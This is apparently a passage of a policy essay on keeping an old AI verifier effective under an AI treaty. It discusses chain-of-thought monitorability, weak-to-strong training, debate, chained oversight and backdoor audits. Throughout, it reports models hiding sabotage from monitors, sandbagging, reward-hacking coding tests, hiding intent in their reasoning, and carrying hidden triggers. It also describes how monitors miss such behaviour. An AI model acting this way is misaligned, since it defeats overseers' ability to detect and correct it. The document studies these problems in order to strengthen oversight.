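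*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds a similar result with a wider set of tasks, putting Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate depends heavily on assumptions because Astra did so well on the existing tasks. A curve fitted to the real results alone gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, and leaving out the tasks it had mastered gave 9 minutes. The benchmarks are public, so contamination could also have inflated these figures.

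Even the lowest of them is higher than the same researchers had forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the best models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If AISI's figure is right, Astra reached the level forecast for 2030 in September 2026. Treaty parties who had relied on this forecast would have expected their verifier's reasoning to stay readable for several more years.

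In OpenAI's main set of monitoring tests, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both Astra and itself, so when it read Astra's work it was in roughly the position of a verifier frozen one generation earlier. It did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the chain of thought and when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions, though this was partly because Astra hid one kind of violation less well.

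A lower score with an older monitor could come from the monitor or from the transcripts it reads. OpenAI's closer reading of the transcripts suggests that missing evidence was the larger problem. Astra wrote less, and it often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought. But the monitor also contributed, and in one coding test the problem was mostly how it distinguished workarounds from cheating. AISI found Astra's compressed style generally understandable, though with more unclear phrases than before. A newer monitor, or one with more context, might understand some of those. Finding out how much of the gap an update could close would require running a stronger monitor on the same transcripts.

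OpenAI then told Astra to carry out harmful side tasks and keep them hidden. Monitors that saw only its reasoning missed far more than they had with Sol, but those that also saw its actions remained much stronger. In one test of sabotage in OpenAI's code, a monitor built for the task and given the full record missed almost nothing. In a test of attacks on a decoy system, a monitor with the full record caught every attack. OpenAI's production system did worse, and sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

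Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor much less when the violation is not trying. OpenAI asked both models to deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of the production system, which saw the full record, caught almost none from either model. A treaty that relies on developers' reported test scores can't count on a monitor to detect when a model has deliberately underperformed.

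Reassuringly, when OpenAI gave Astra a hidden maths task that it couldn't do without written reasoning, a monitor with the full record always detected the task. For now, violations that take long planning should still leave evidence, but what counts as long is changing quickly.

### Capability alone, or other changes too?

The drop was surprising partly because OpenAI's earlier results had been encouraging. Guan and colleagues, whose work OpenAI announced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), had followed two frontier models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the second model's training. They concluded that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability at that scale, but cautioned that two runs were too few to settle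 the matter.

OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The older result measured how well monitors performed, so this finding doesn't strictly contradict it, but it shows how quickly a finding about one generation of models can stop applying to the next.

OpenAI attributes the increase in control mainly to growing capability. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase. It also found that control rises together with the ability to work without written reasoning. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three causes, which aren't purely about capability. Better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning,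 and models are getting better at managing their own reasoning. The third cause has more to do with how developers train and use the models. Reasoning now mixes with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise, and this blurs the line they had drawn around the chain of thought.

Some outside critics doubt that capability can explain such a large drop. They argue that Astra is far above the earlier trend, and they cite press reports that it uses a small amount of recurrent depth. In this design, a model processes the same text several times before writing the next word, so it can do more thinking where no monitor can read it.

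OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives each side some support. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, which fits the capability explanation. But some architectural changes also improve reasoning without writing, and both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, though it expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. Its September statement about architecture covered only control over the reasoning, so architecture could still have contributed to what Astra can do without writing. A mixture of causes seems more likely than capability alone.

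Why the verifier has gone stale matters for a treaty. If the cause is capability, every stronger generation of systems will leave less for a verifier to read, however often the states update the verifier. If design and training choices cause much of the loss, the states could agree to limit those choices.

### Restoring the evidence

The states can start with agents' actions, which the example case files already include. The files should contain every command an agent gave to a software tool and every result it received, so that the verifier has something to read even when the agent writes little or no reasoning. Reruns can confirm that the record is genuine.

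Another source is a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network while it works. These exist even when the model writes nothing. Pachocki sees great value in combining them with the chain of thought, and OpenAI is working on it, but the method is not yet proven as a replacement. It would also be awkward to use under a treaty, because either operators would have to save enormous amounts of data or the facility would need the model's weights to reproduce the activations. A monitor that reads activations would probably need retraining for each model it covers, and the states would have to examine each retraining as another update.

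Limits on opaque architectures would protect the evidence in models' written reasoning before it disappears. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls monitoring of this reasoning imperfect but promising. A treaty could cap the number of sequential computing steps a model takes before it writes a word. A simple program could count those steps in the declared code, so an old verifier could enforce the cap as well as a new one. But models could get better at using the steps they have, and developers would resist a rule that made their models less efficient. OpenAI says it won't let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are well aligned, but as of September it hadn't specified the limit.

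The states could also require more written reasoning for sensitive work. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model reasoning at length can often match a larger one reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. The operator would need more computing power and sometimes get slightly worse results. Guan and colleagues also improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests by asking the system follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind its answers. The facility could do this in a suspicious case if the operator kept the same version of the model available.

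## Whether a weaker verifier can supervise a stronger system

Better evidence would help any verifier, but an old one may still struggle to judge a system far beyond its own level. In ordinary life, a tax inspector can check the work of cleverer accountants because they have to show her receipts. AI researchers have tried to give weak models a similar advantage. They have trained strong models on a weak model's judgements, made two strong systems argue in front of a weak judge, given the weak overseer more time and tools, and worked out how overseers might form a chain. Most of this work compares models at one moment, whereas a frozen verifier faces systems that keep improving.

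### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could one day train models smarter than themselves. They used a small model to stand in for the people and a large one for the smarter system.

1. They trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
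2. They trained the large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling it could reach with perfect teaching.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

PGR = (student − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 85% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. A student that only copied its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

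Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training favoured the student's own confident answers. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, but recovery could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20% even when teacher and student were close in size.

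Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student already has much of the knowledge it needs, and the labels mainly specify which task to perform. The result therefore doesn't help a frozen verifier, because the improvement comes from training the student, and no student is trained when the verifier reads a case file. The monitored system may have information showing that its file conceals a violation, but the verifier can't use it. If developers trained their systems on the verdicts, the systems would probably adapt to the verifier's weaknesses.

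The method is more useful for building the next verifier. Suppose the old verifier detects 60% of violations, and a newer model trained on correct answers would detect 85%. If the states trained the newer model only on the old verifier's verdicts, it would detect 80% at a PGR of 0.8, but only 62.5% at 0.1. Reading case files takes open-ended judgement, so the poor result with chatbot replies is probably the better guide. The states have planted violations with known answers, and should train on those wherever they can. They would need the old verifier's verdicts mainly for kinds of violation that are hard to plant convincingly.

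Those labels carry the old verifier's blind spots. In Burns and colleagues' chatbot test, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse as they began to learn the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds mathematically that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and it advises against training the student for too long. Unfamiliar material makes the problem worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students tested under 19 kinds of image distortion did worse than their weak teachers on 11 of them. An old verifier would face a similar problem when labelling the work of new systems.

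AI agents have since found much better training methods, at least for small models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic that the newsletter Import AI covered in April 2026. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion.

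The best method also worked on mathematics and code, but a second one failed on code. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see each score, which requires a test set with correct answers. Two states with a stock of planted violations could search for their next verifier the same way, but they would have to withhold some violations to check that the winning method also works on ones not used in the search.

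### Two strong systems in front of a weak judge

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that two AI systems argue before a judge. Each system has an incentive to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them, and one demonstrated flaw can be enough to reject an argument.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total chip-hours in a million-line log. The verifier asks each for its subtotal at the middle line. If the subtotals differ, the first error is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. After 20 such questions, one line remains, and the verifier checks it. Even an old verifier can do this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts that, in theory, a judge with modest computing power could settle vastly harder problems this way if both debaters played perfectly. But the question of what an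 AI agent was trying to do can't be split into lines to check, so the judge has to weigh the arguments.

The measured gains from debate are uneven. The same paper's review of earlier work describes good results in reading comprehension, where debaters can quote from a text that the judge hasn't seen, and weaker results elsewhere. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. The two judges were almost equally accurate beforehand, so the states couldn't have used those scores to predict which one debate would help. The states would have to test the candidate verifier with real debates before freezing it.

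A verifier also seems to need a minimum level of ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) advises against using judges weaker than GPT-4 Turbo because results with weaker judges were often confusing. Any plausible verifier is now well above that level, but the arguments it has to follow will get harder.

A frozen judge may also need a different oversight format as it falls behind. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two systems work through their disagreement step by step and present the result to the judge. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Weak judges seem to find an agreed chain of steps easier to check than two sophisticated opposing cases. However, this method depends on the two systems cooperating, which a treaty can't safely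 rely on.

Debate works only if each debater is really trying to defeat the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without strictly opposed rewards, debaters have reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a basic design in which both debaters are copies of one model. If the developer under inspection supplied both, the debater assigned to find problems could raise weak objections and lose on purpose.

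The verifier would then, in effect, hear from only one side, which researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which the lone adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Both human and AI judges were less accurate than when they heard a debate. In the tests with people, many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A developer's safety case is also a consultancy, so the verifier should hear a rival's reply before accepting it.

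Rival states are well placed to supply that reply. One state's newest model could defend the file and the other's could attack it, while the frozen verifier judged. Each state could replace its debater at any time, since neither would have to trust the other's model. The attacking model would need to read the rival state's secrets, so it would have to run inside the sealed facility under the same rules as the verifier.

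A state might still gain from a false accusation, so the treaty would need a penalty for referrals that inspectors dismiss. Two states that were both cheating might hold back from exposing each other. A debater might also learn to exploit a flaw in the judge, and a judge whose weights both sides have held for two years is easier to exploit than a new one.

### More time and better tools for the same weights

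The states could also give the old model more time to reason or more information. OpenAI tested many monitors on the work of GPT-5 Thinking, and those that could reason did better when allowed to reason for longer. In a second comparison, using o4-mini's work, longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. OpenAI shows these gains as curves without a headline figure, but other studies give figures for similar changes.

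A weaker verifier gains most from access to the stronger system's chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a much stronger OpenAI model during its training. The stronger model had found two simple ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases from actions and outputs alone, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. Its flags were about equally precise in both conditions, matching one of the two known cheats 81% of the time without the reasoning and 77% with it.

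The second kind of help comes from ordinary software. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 records in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out a hidden harmful task during system-administration work. They removed all of the model's reasoning from the records. Each monitor first picked out suspicious steps and then scored them. Programs added hints to the record by linking actions that touched the same file, running standard security scanners, and comparing each action with a list of what the task allowed.

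At a false alarm rate of 5%, the hints raised detection by up to 19 percentage points for very weak monitors and up to 8 for somewhat stronger ones. One of the six monitors didn't improve at that rate. The best detected 51.8% of these deliberately difficult attacks.

To compare such gains with frontier progress, one can turn them into Elo points:

points gained = 400 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

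The odds are the ratio of caught to missed violations or, for a debate judge, of right to wrong answers. If the monitored systems gain 200 points a year at the task, as in the earlier illustration, a gain of 100 points offsets six months of their progress.

| Change | Before → after | Elo points | Months offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o also reads the chain of thought | 60% → 95% | 441 | 26 |
| Program-analysis hints, an 8-point gain (starting level assumed) | 44% → 52% | 56 | 3 |
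| Qwen3.6-Flash scores the evidence five times | 51% → 60% | 63 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini scores the evidence five times | 43% → 49% | 42 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 hears a debate | 84.9% → 90.4% | 90 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 hears a debate | 85.3% → 79.0% | −75 | −5 |
| A newer model replaces GPT-4.1-mini in the scoring stage | 18% → 46% | 236 | 14 |

If the monitored systems gained 400 points a year, each change would offset half as many months. Even if the example verifier, with its detection rate of 60%, gained the full 19 points from hints, that would offset only about 10 months at the slower rate. The figures for repeated scoring and the newer model come from tests with 200 attacks, so a difference of a few points may be chance. The gains may also overlap, in which case the states couldn't add them together.

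The 26-month gain from reading the chain of thought is less useful than it looks. The two cheats were so simple that a text search could find them afterwards. Baker and colleagues also found that too much training with a reward for satisfying the monitor taught a model to keep cheating without revealing its intent in its reasoning. A verifier that reads the chain of thought from its first day has this gain from the start and can't get it again in its second year, when the newest systems may write out less of their reasoning.

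Repeated scoring is easier to save for later. The computing budget is frozen, so raising it counts as an update, but the states could write scheduled increases into the treaty from the start. The verifier might score each file once in the first year, three times in the second and five times in the third. A deterministic verifier would give the same answer every time, so the states would also have to fix a different random seed for each pass. Even with different seeds, errors caused by a lack of understanding would mostly recur.

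Instructions can also help, but the same text may help one model and not another. A sceptically worded description of how an agent might try to deceive its monitor raised GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate from 43% to 60%, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 18% to 14%. Such a description reflects the deceptions known when it was written, so it would become outdated along with the rest of the configuration.

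Extra computing time can also be used for follow-up questions. OpenAI found that asking the monitored model the same question repeatedly and showing the monitor all the resulting reasoning improved detection more than asking once. Showing only the model's answers helped less, so the gain depends on the model reasoning openly about its own conduct. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

All these measures raise the verifier's starting point but do not change how fast the monitored systems improve, so a four-month gain in the first year is still a four-month gain in the third. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, with Qwen3.6-Flash, from 2026, helped more than hints or repeated scoring. Most of the benefit came from the scoring stage, where changing the model raised detection from 18% to 46%. Changing it in both stages raised detection to 51%. With GPT-5.4-mini as the newer model, the figures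 were 35% and 43%. The states might therefore get much of the benefit of an update by replacing only the model that makes the final judgement.

A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), AI models negotiated the sale of a used car that only the seller knew had a failing transmission. A monitor with 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and alerted the buyer to any concealment. Buyers walked away more often after alerts, but weaker buyer models often couldn't turn an alert into a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals. Inspectors can open an investigation based on a verdict alone, much as a buyer can walk away after an alert. Working out what a much more capable system has done is harder, and inspectors will probably need help from current AI models even if the verifier is old.

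### Chains of verifiers

Instead of relying on the old verifier to judge the frontier, the states could have it examine a slightly stronger successor, which would later examine the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check in the chain has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain holds is a product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*

Each *p* comes from the Elo formula. If *D* is the total gap in general ability and the chain has *n* equal steps, the ratings at step *j* are

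*Gⱼ* = (*j* − 1) × *m_G* × *D*/*n* and *Hⱼ* = *h* + *j* × *m_H* × *D*/*n*

*G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is the overseen system's. Their slopes, *m_G* and *m_H*, are the task skill each gains per point of general ability. The first overseer's rating is set at 0, and *h* is the rating of an overseen system with the same general ability, so an *h* of −200 gives the overseer a 200-point advantage.

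Each added step makes the individual checks easier but adds another chance to fail. The table shows the result for a gap of 400 points when both slopes are 1.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 points | 76% | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| 200 points | 24% | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |

Small steps help when the task strongly favours the overseer, and they help more as the gap widens. With a 600-point advantage and an 800-point gap, taking four steps instead of one raises the chance of success from 24% to 68%. As the overseer's advantage grows, the best number of steps for a gap of *D* approaches *D* × ln(10)/400, or about 2.3 for a gap of 400. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one large step is best, though it will usually fail.

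Engels and colleagues applied the formula to their four games, using the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 9.4% of the time in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate, the last barely better than guessing. In Backdoor Code, two steps beat one only over a middle range of gaps. These results are projections from fitted lines, and a gap of 400 is wider than the 274 points between the weakest and strongest models in the study. Even so, they are a poor basis for trusting a verifier to vet a much stronger successor on its own.

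Training experiments show a similar pattern. When Burns and colleagues passed labels through two intermediate models instead of directly from the smallest to the largest, students recovered more of the gap in chess, but only slightly more on language tasks and no more on chatbot preferences. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a teacher of its own size than with one of 1.5 billion. If the old verifier helps train the next one, a modest step up in capability is therefore probably safer, but a series of such steps may not work for treaty judgements.

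The success rates assume that the overseen system tries to get past the overseer every time. Most candidate verifiers would presumably be sound. Suppose 5% of them contain a hidden trigger and the examination misses 40% of those. Each update then carries a 2% risk of letting in a compromised verifier. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long a series of such risks takes to reach even odds of failure:

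half-life = interval × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − risk)

At a 2% risk per update, that is about 34 updates, which would take 17 years if the states update every six months and 69 years if they update every two years. Updating every six months is as safe as updating every two years only if each six-month update carries about a quarter of the risk. A smaller step probably makes the successor's ordinary mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make a hidden trigger easier to find.

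The product also assumes that the checks are independent. A compromised verifier could approve a compromised successor, and then every later check would be worthless. The states can reduce this danger by keeping the first version, whose hash they both still hold, and having it examine every successor alongside the current version and their own experts. The first version would miss more each time, but compromised versions in between would not affect it.

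## What each update costs in trust

However carefully the states vet a new verifier, they pay something to accept it. This trust cost has five parts, which they can estimate separately:

- the labour and time that both sides spend on examining the new version
- the chance that someone has tampered with it and the examiners miss this
- the track record that the old version built up and the new one lacks
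- the secrets that a state or company gives away by supplying a stronger model
- the opportunity for either side to delay approval or demand something in return

Labour is the easiest part to estimate. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members photograph each other's territory from the air, gives an idea of the scale. In September 2018, 72 experts arrived in Russia to examine one type of aircraft and its cameras, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights*. The event lasted ten days, so it took about 720 person-days if everyone stayed.

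AI specialists cost more than camera experts. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If each of the two states had 30 such engineers examine a new verifier for three months, at $1 million a year each, they would spend a total of $15 million. States can afford that, but AI companies want the same people, and the new verifier falls further behind frontier systems while the engineers examine it.

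### How reliably auditors find hidden behaviour

A candidate verifier could contain a hidden trigger that makes it approve bad files, so the states would want to know how often examiners find such triggers.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of auditing, *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two more to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

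The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

Changing the audit method may help more than repeating the audit. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. Treaty examiners would therefore need a wide range of tools, and people who know how to use them. When the agent had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, it left the tool unused in two thirds of its attempts.

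These figures could be too low for a treaty, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a current agent would probably do better. They could also be too high, because narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a hidden behaviour that developed more gradually.

Human experts have also struggled to identify models that underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team of three or four people had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the second team had correctly identified one of them, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models, which the first team had given odd but harmless habits. After another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, it had classified two of the five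 correctly.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The states could train a copy of a candidate verifier on one worked example and see whether its detection rate jumps. But some honest models improved as well, so this training is better at removing deliberate underperformance than at proving it. The game also included only five models, too few to estimate a general detection rate.

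Research on triggers offers somewhat better results, mostly on small models:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. Both types of model had fewer than 400 million parameters, and the method did worse when the training had included a countermeasure.
- Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. They found backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. A single starting prompt worked only 19.2% of the time, so they used 20.
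- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that lightly training a model on a small, fixed set of examples can expose hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it properly with other methods.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to the treaty case, a set of roughly 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters built to test defenders. The defender has the weights and knows what misbehaviour to fear, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found the right one. Trying candidates one by one found it wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. Real examiners couldn't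 be sure their list included the trigger. No method reliably exposed every backdoor.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, studied AI backdoors for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. It also finds that nobody can yet remove a known backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, so two states that find one should reject the model instead of repairing it. Ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident, so if examiners find a phrase that makes the verifier approve bad files, they may be unable to tell whether the supplier planted it. The states could then end up in a dispute over an honest mistake.

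The examination still lowers the risk. If *p* is the chance that a candidate contains a hidden trigger, *d* is the chance that the examiners find it, and they never reject a clean model, the risk that remains after a clean examination is

*q* = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Suspicion beforehand (*p*) | Remaining risk if examiners find 58% | Remaining risk if examiners find 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
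| 30% | 15% | 25% |

The detection figures come from AuditBench, whose hidden behaviours differ from a treaty trigger, so the table only illustrates the scale. At these detection rates, a state's initial suspicion affects its conclusion more than the examination does. Two states could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to accept the model, because the state that built it has less reason to suspect it.

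The states can lower the suspicion by choosing a model that its maker published before anyone knew it would be a candidate, or by drawing lots among several. If the update only retrains the existing verifier on agreed data, both sides can rerun the training and compare the weights. A trigger would then have to be in the data, which they can read, or in the version they already use.

### The lost track record

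A verifier also earns trust by working without a serious failure. The rule for clean random checks applies here too, with the verifier's own failures in place of violations. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean cases, the limit is again 1%.

This rule doesn't suit ordinary mistakes, because the example verifier misses 4 violations and raises 49 false alarms in every 1,000 files and so would never have a clean record. The states could instead count grave failures, which are verdicts that no careful reader could defend, such as passing a file that openly records a banned training run. Suppose human reviewers check 25 random files a month and find no grave failure.

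| Time in service | Files reviewed | Upper limit on grave failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75 | 3.9% |
| 6 months | 150 | 2.0% |
| 12 months | 300 | 1.0% |
| 24 months | 600 | 0.5% |

The limit returns to its highest value with every new model. If the states replaced the verifier every six months and had no other evidence, they could never show a limit below 2%.

Even 300 files judged without error are weak evidence about missed violations, because only about six of them would contain one. If the verifier catches all six, the upper limit on its rate of grave misses is still 39%. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch 300 blatant violations in a row, and the states would have to plant nearly all of them.

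Replaying old cases recovers part of the record quickly. If the operators have kept their files, as in Cankaya's design, the facility can run the new version on the 300 that were reviewed. If the new version makes no grave mistake, the same 1% limit applies to it for files like last year's, without a year's wait.

The states can also run both versions side by side for a while, with only the old one's verdict counting. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the sum of two shares:

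P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails and old is right)

Because there are only two possible verdicts, the new version can be wrong where the old one is right only when they disagree, so reviewers need to read only the disagreements. Suppose the two versions read 3,000 files over three months and disagree on 150, and reviewers find no grave mistake by the new version among those. The share of files that only the new version gets gravely wrong is then below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the old version's limit is 1%, the new version's is 1.1%. On its own, the new version could establish a limit of only 3.9% after three months. Each of the two limits added together has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the states can be at least 90% confident in the sum.

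This calculation relies on the old version's record, which may be out of date. The states are replacing the old verifier because it has become worse at reading new systems' work, and its 1% limit comes partly from files that older systems produced. If both versions misread the newest work in the same way, their results will match and nobody will review the file.

Replays are also weaker evidence when one state supplied the new model, because that state knows its own old files and could have trained the model to do well on them. The rival state should therefore give most weight to results on its own files and on new planted violations, which leaves it fewer cases to rely on.

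No number of old or parallel cases can rule out a hidden trigger. The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but a cheating state would choose when to use the trigger and could keep it out of every test. The old version has also withstood whatever its opponents tried while it was in use, and its successor can build that part of the record only through use.

### Secrets and bargaining power

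Whoever supplies a stronger model gives up some of their lead, because a rival that receives the weights can study the design, adapt the model to other uses and run it without paying. The states can avoid this by waiting for an open-weight model of the same standard, but on Epoch AI's index that has recently meant accepting a verifier about 8 points behind the best public model.

Examiners might instead test the weights without taking a copy. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and ran it on data that each kept private. The same method would keep the examiners' tests private, which matters because a supplier could otherwise train its model to pass them. But a great power might still break the hardware's protection. The rival examining the weights would also have less freedom to experiment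 than with its own copy, so it would be more likely to miss something.

A stronger verifier may also worry the state whose files it reads. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better analysis helps a monitor detect violations but also lets it infer more about permitted work. In the example, the facility limits the leak by releasing only one of two verdicts per file. Even a model built to leak secrets could send at most 1,000 bits a month through these verdicts, or about 125 characters of text.

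Either side can refuse to sign an update until it gets a concession on another issue, and genuine technical doubts give it a respectable reason to refuse. Daley expects some objections to compute limits to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", and objections to new weights could be used the same way. No audit can prove that a model is clean, so a state could always ask for another test.

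### Eight years from film to digital

The Open Skies Treaty shows how long states can take to replace an approved instrument. Its members signed it in 1992, when aerial photographers still used film, and limited the cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres. That is enough to recognise a tank but not to see its antenna.

Intensive work on digital cameras for the Open Skies Treaty began in 2006. *Open Skies in Turbulence* (Spitzer, 2023) describes four years of discussions and tests to overcome reservations, mostly Russian ones, before the treaty's commission allowed the cameras in 2010. The commission decides by consensus, and in 2011 an unrelated dispute stopped its regular decision-making sessions from January to October. Turkey objected to any agenda that mentioned Cyprus's application to join the treaty, while Greece insisted on keeping the application on the agenda.

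Russia then became the first member to seek approval for a digital system. Russia reported about 300 flight and ground tests over three years, and 64 experts from 22 states attended the certification, according to Defense Mirror's *Russia To Use Digital Video Cameras On Surveillance Flights*. The United States took another eight months to sign because some of its agencies were suspicious of what the new camera could gather. The system made its first treaty flight in July 2014 (Spitzer 2019, *Cooperative transparency*), about eight years after the work began.

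The argument resumed when Russia wanted to put digital cameras on another aircraft. In March 2016, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* called this surprising, since treaty members had discussed the change for a decade and the United States was developing digital cameras too. The United States approved the aircraft that June. In September 2018, it was the only one of 23 states to refuse to certify a newer Russian plane, and it gave no explanation. It reversed its decision eight days later, according to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018).

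The United States had promoted digital cameras since 2005 but did not award a $37 million contract for its own until 2016. Members of Congress made the money depend partly on the administration confirming that it had penalized Russia for violating the Open Skies Treaty. In 2019, Spitzer expected the cameras to be certified in autumn 2020 or spring 2021. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia began its own withdrawal soon afterwards (Congressional Research Service, *The Open Skies Treaty*, 2021).

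An AI treaty between two states might go better in some respects than Open Skies, which had 34 members. It would face fewer vetoes, and a dispute like the one over Cyprus would be less likely to stop it. A shared verifier would also need approval only once per version, whereas Open Skies required separate approval for each aircraft.

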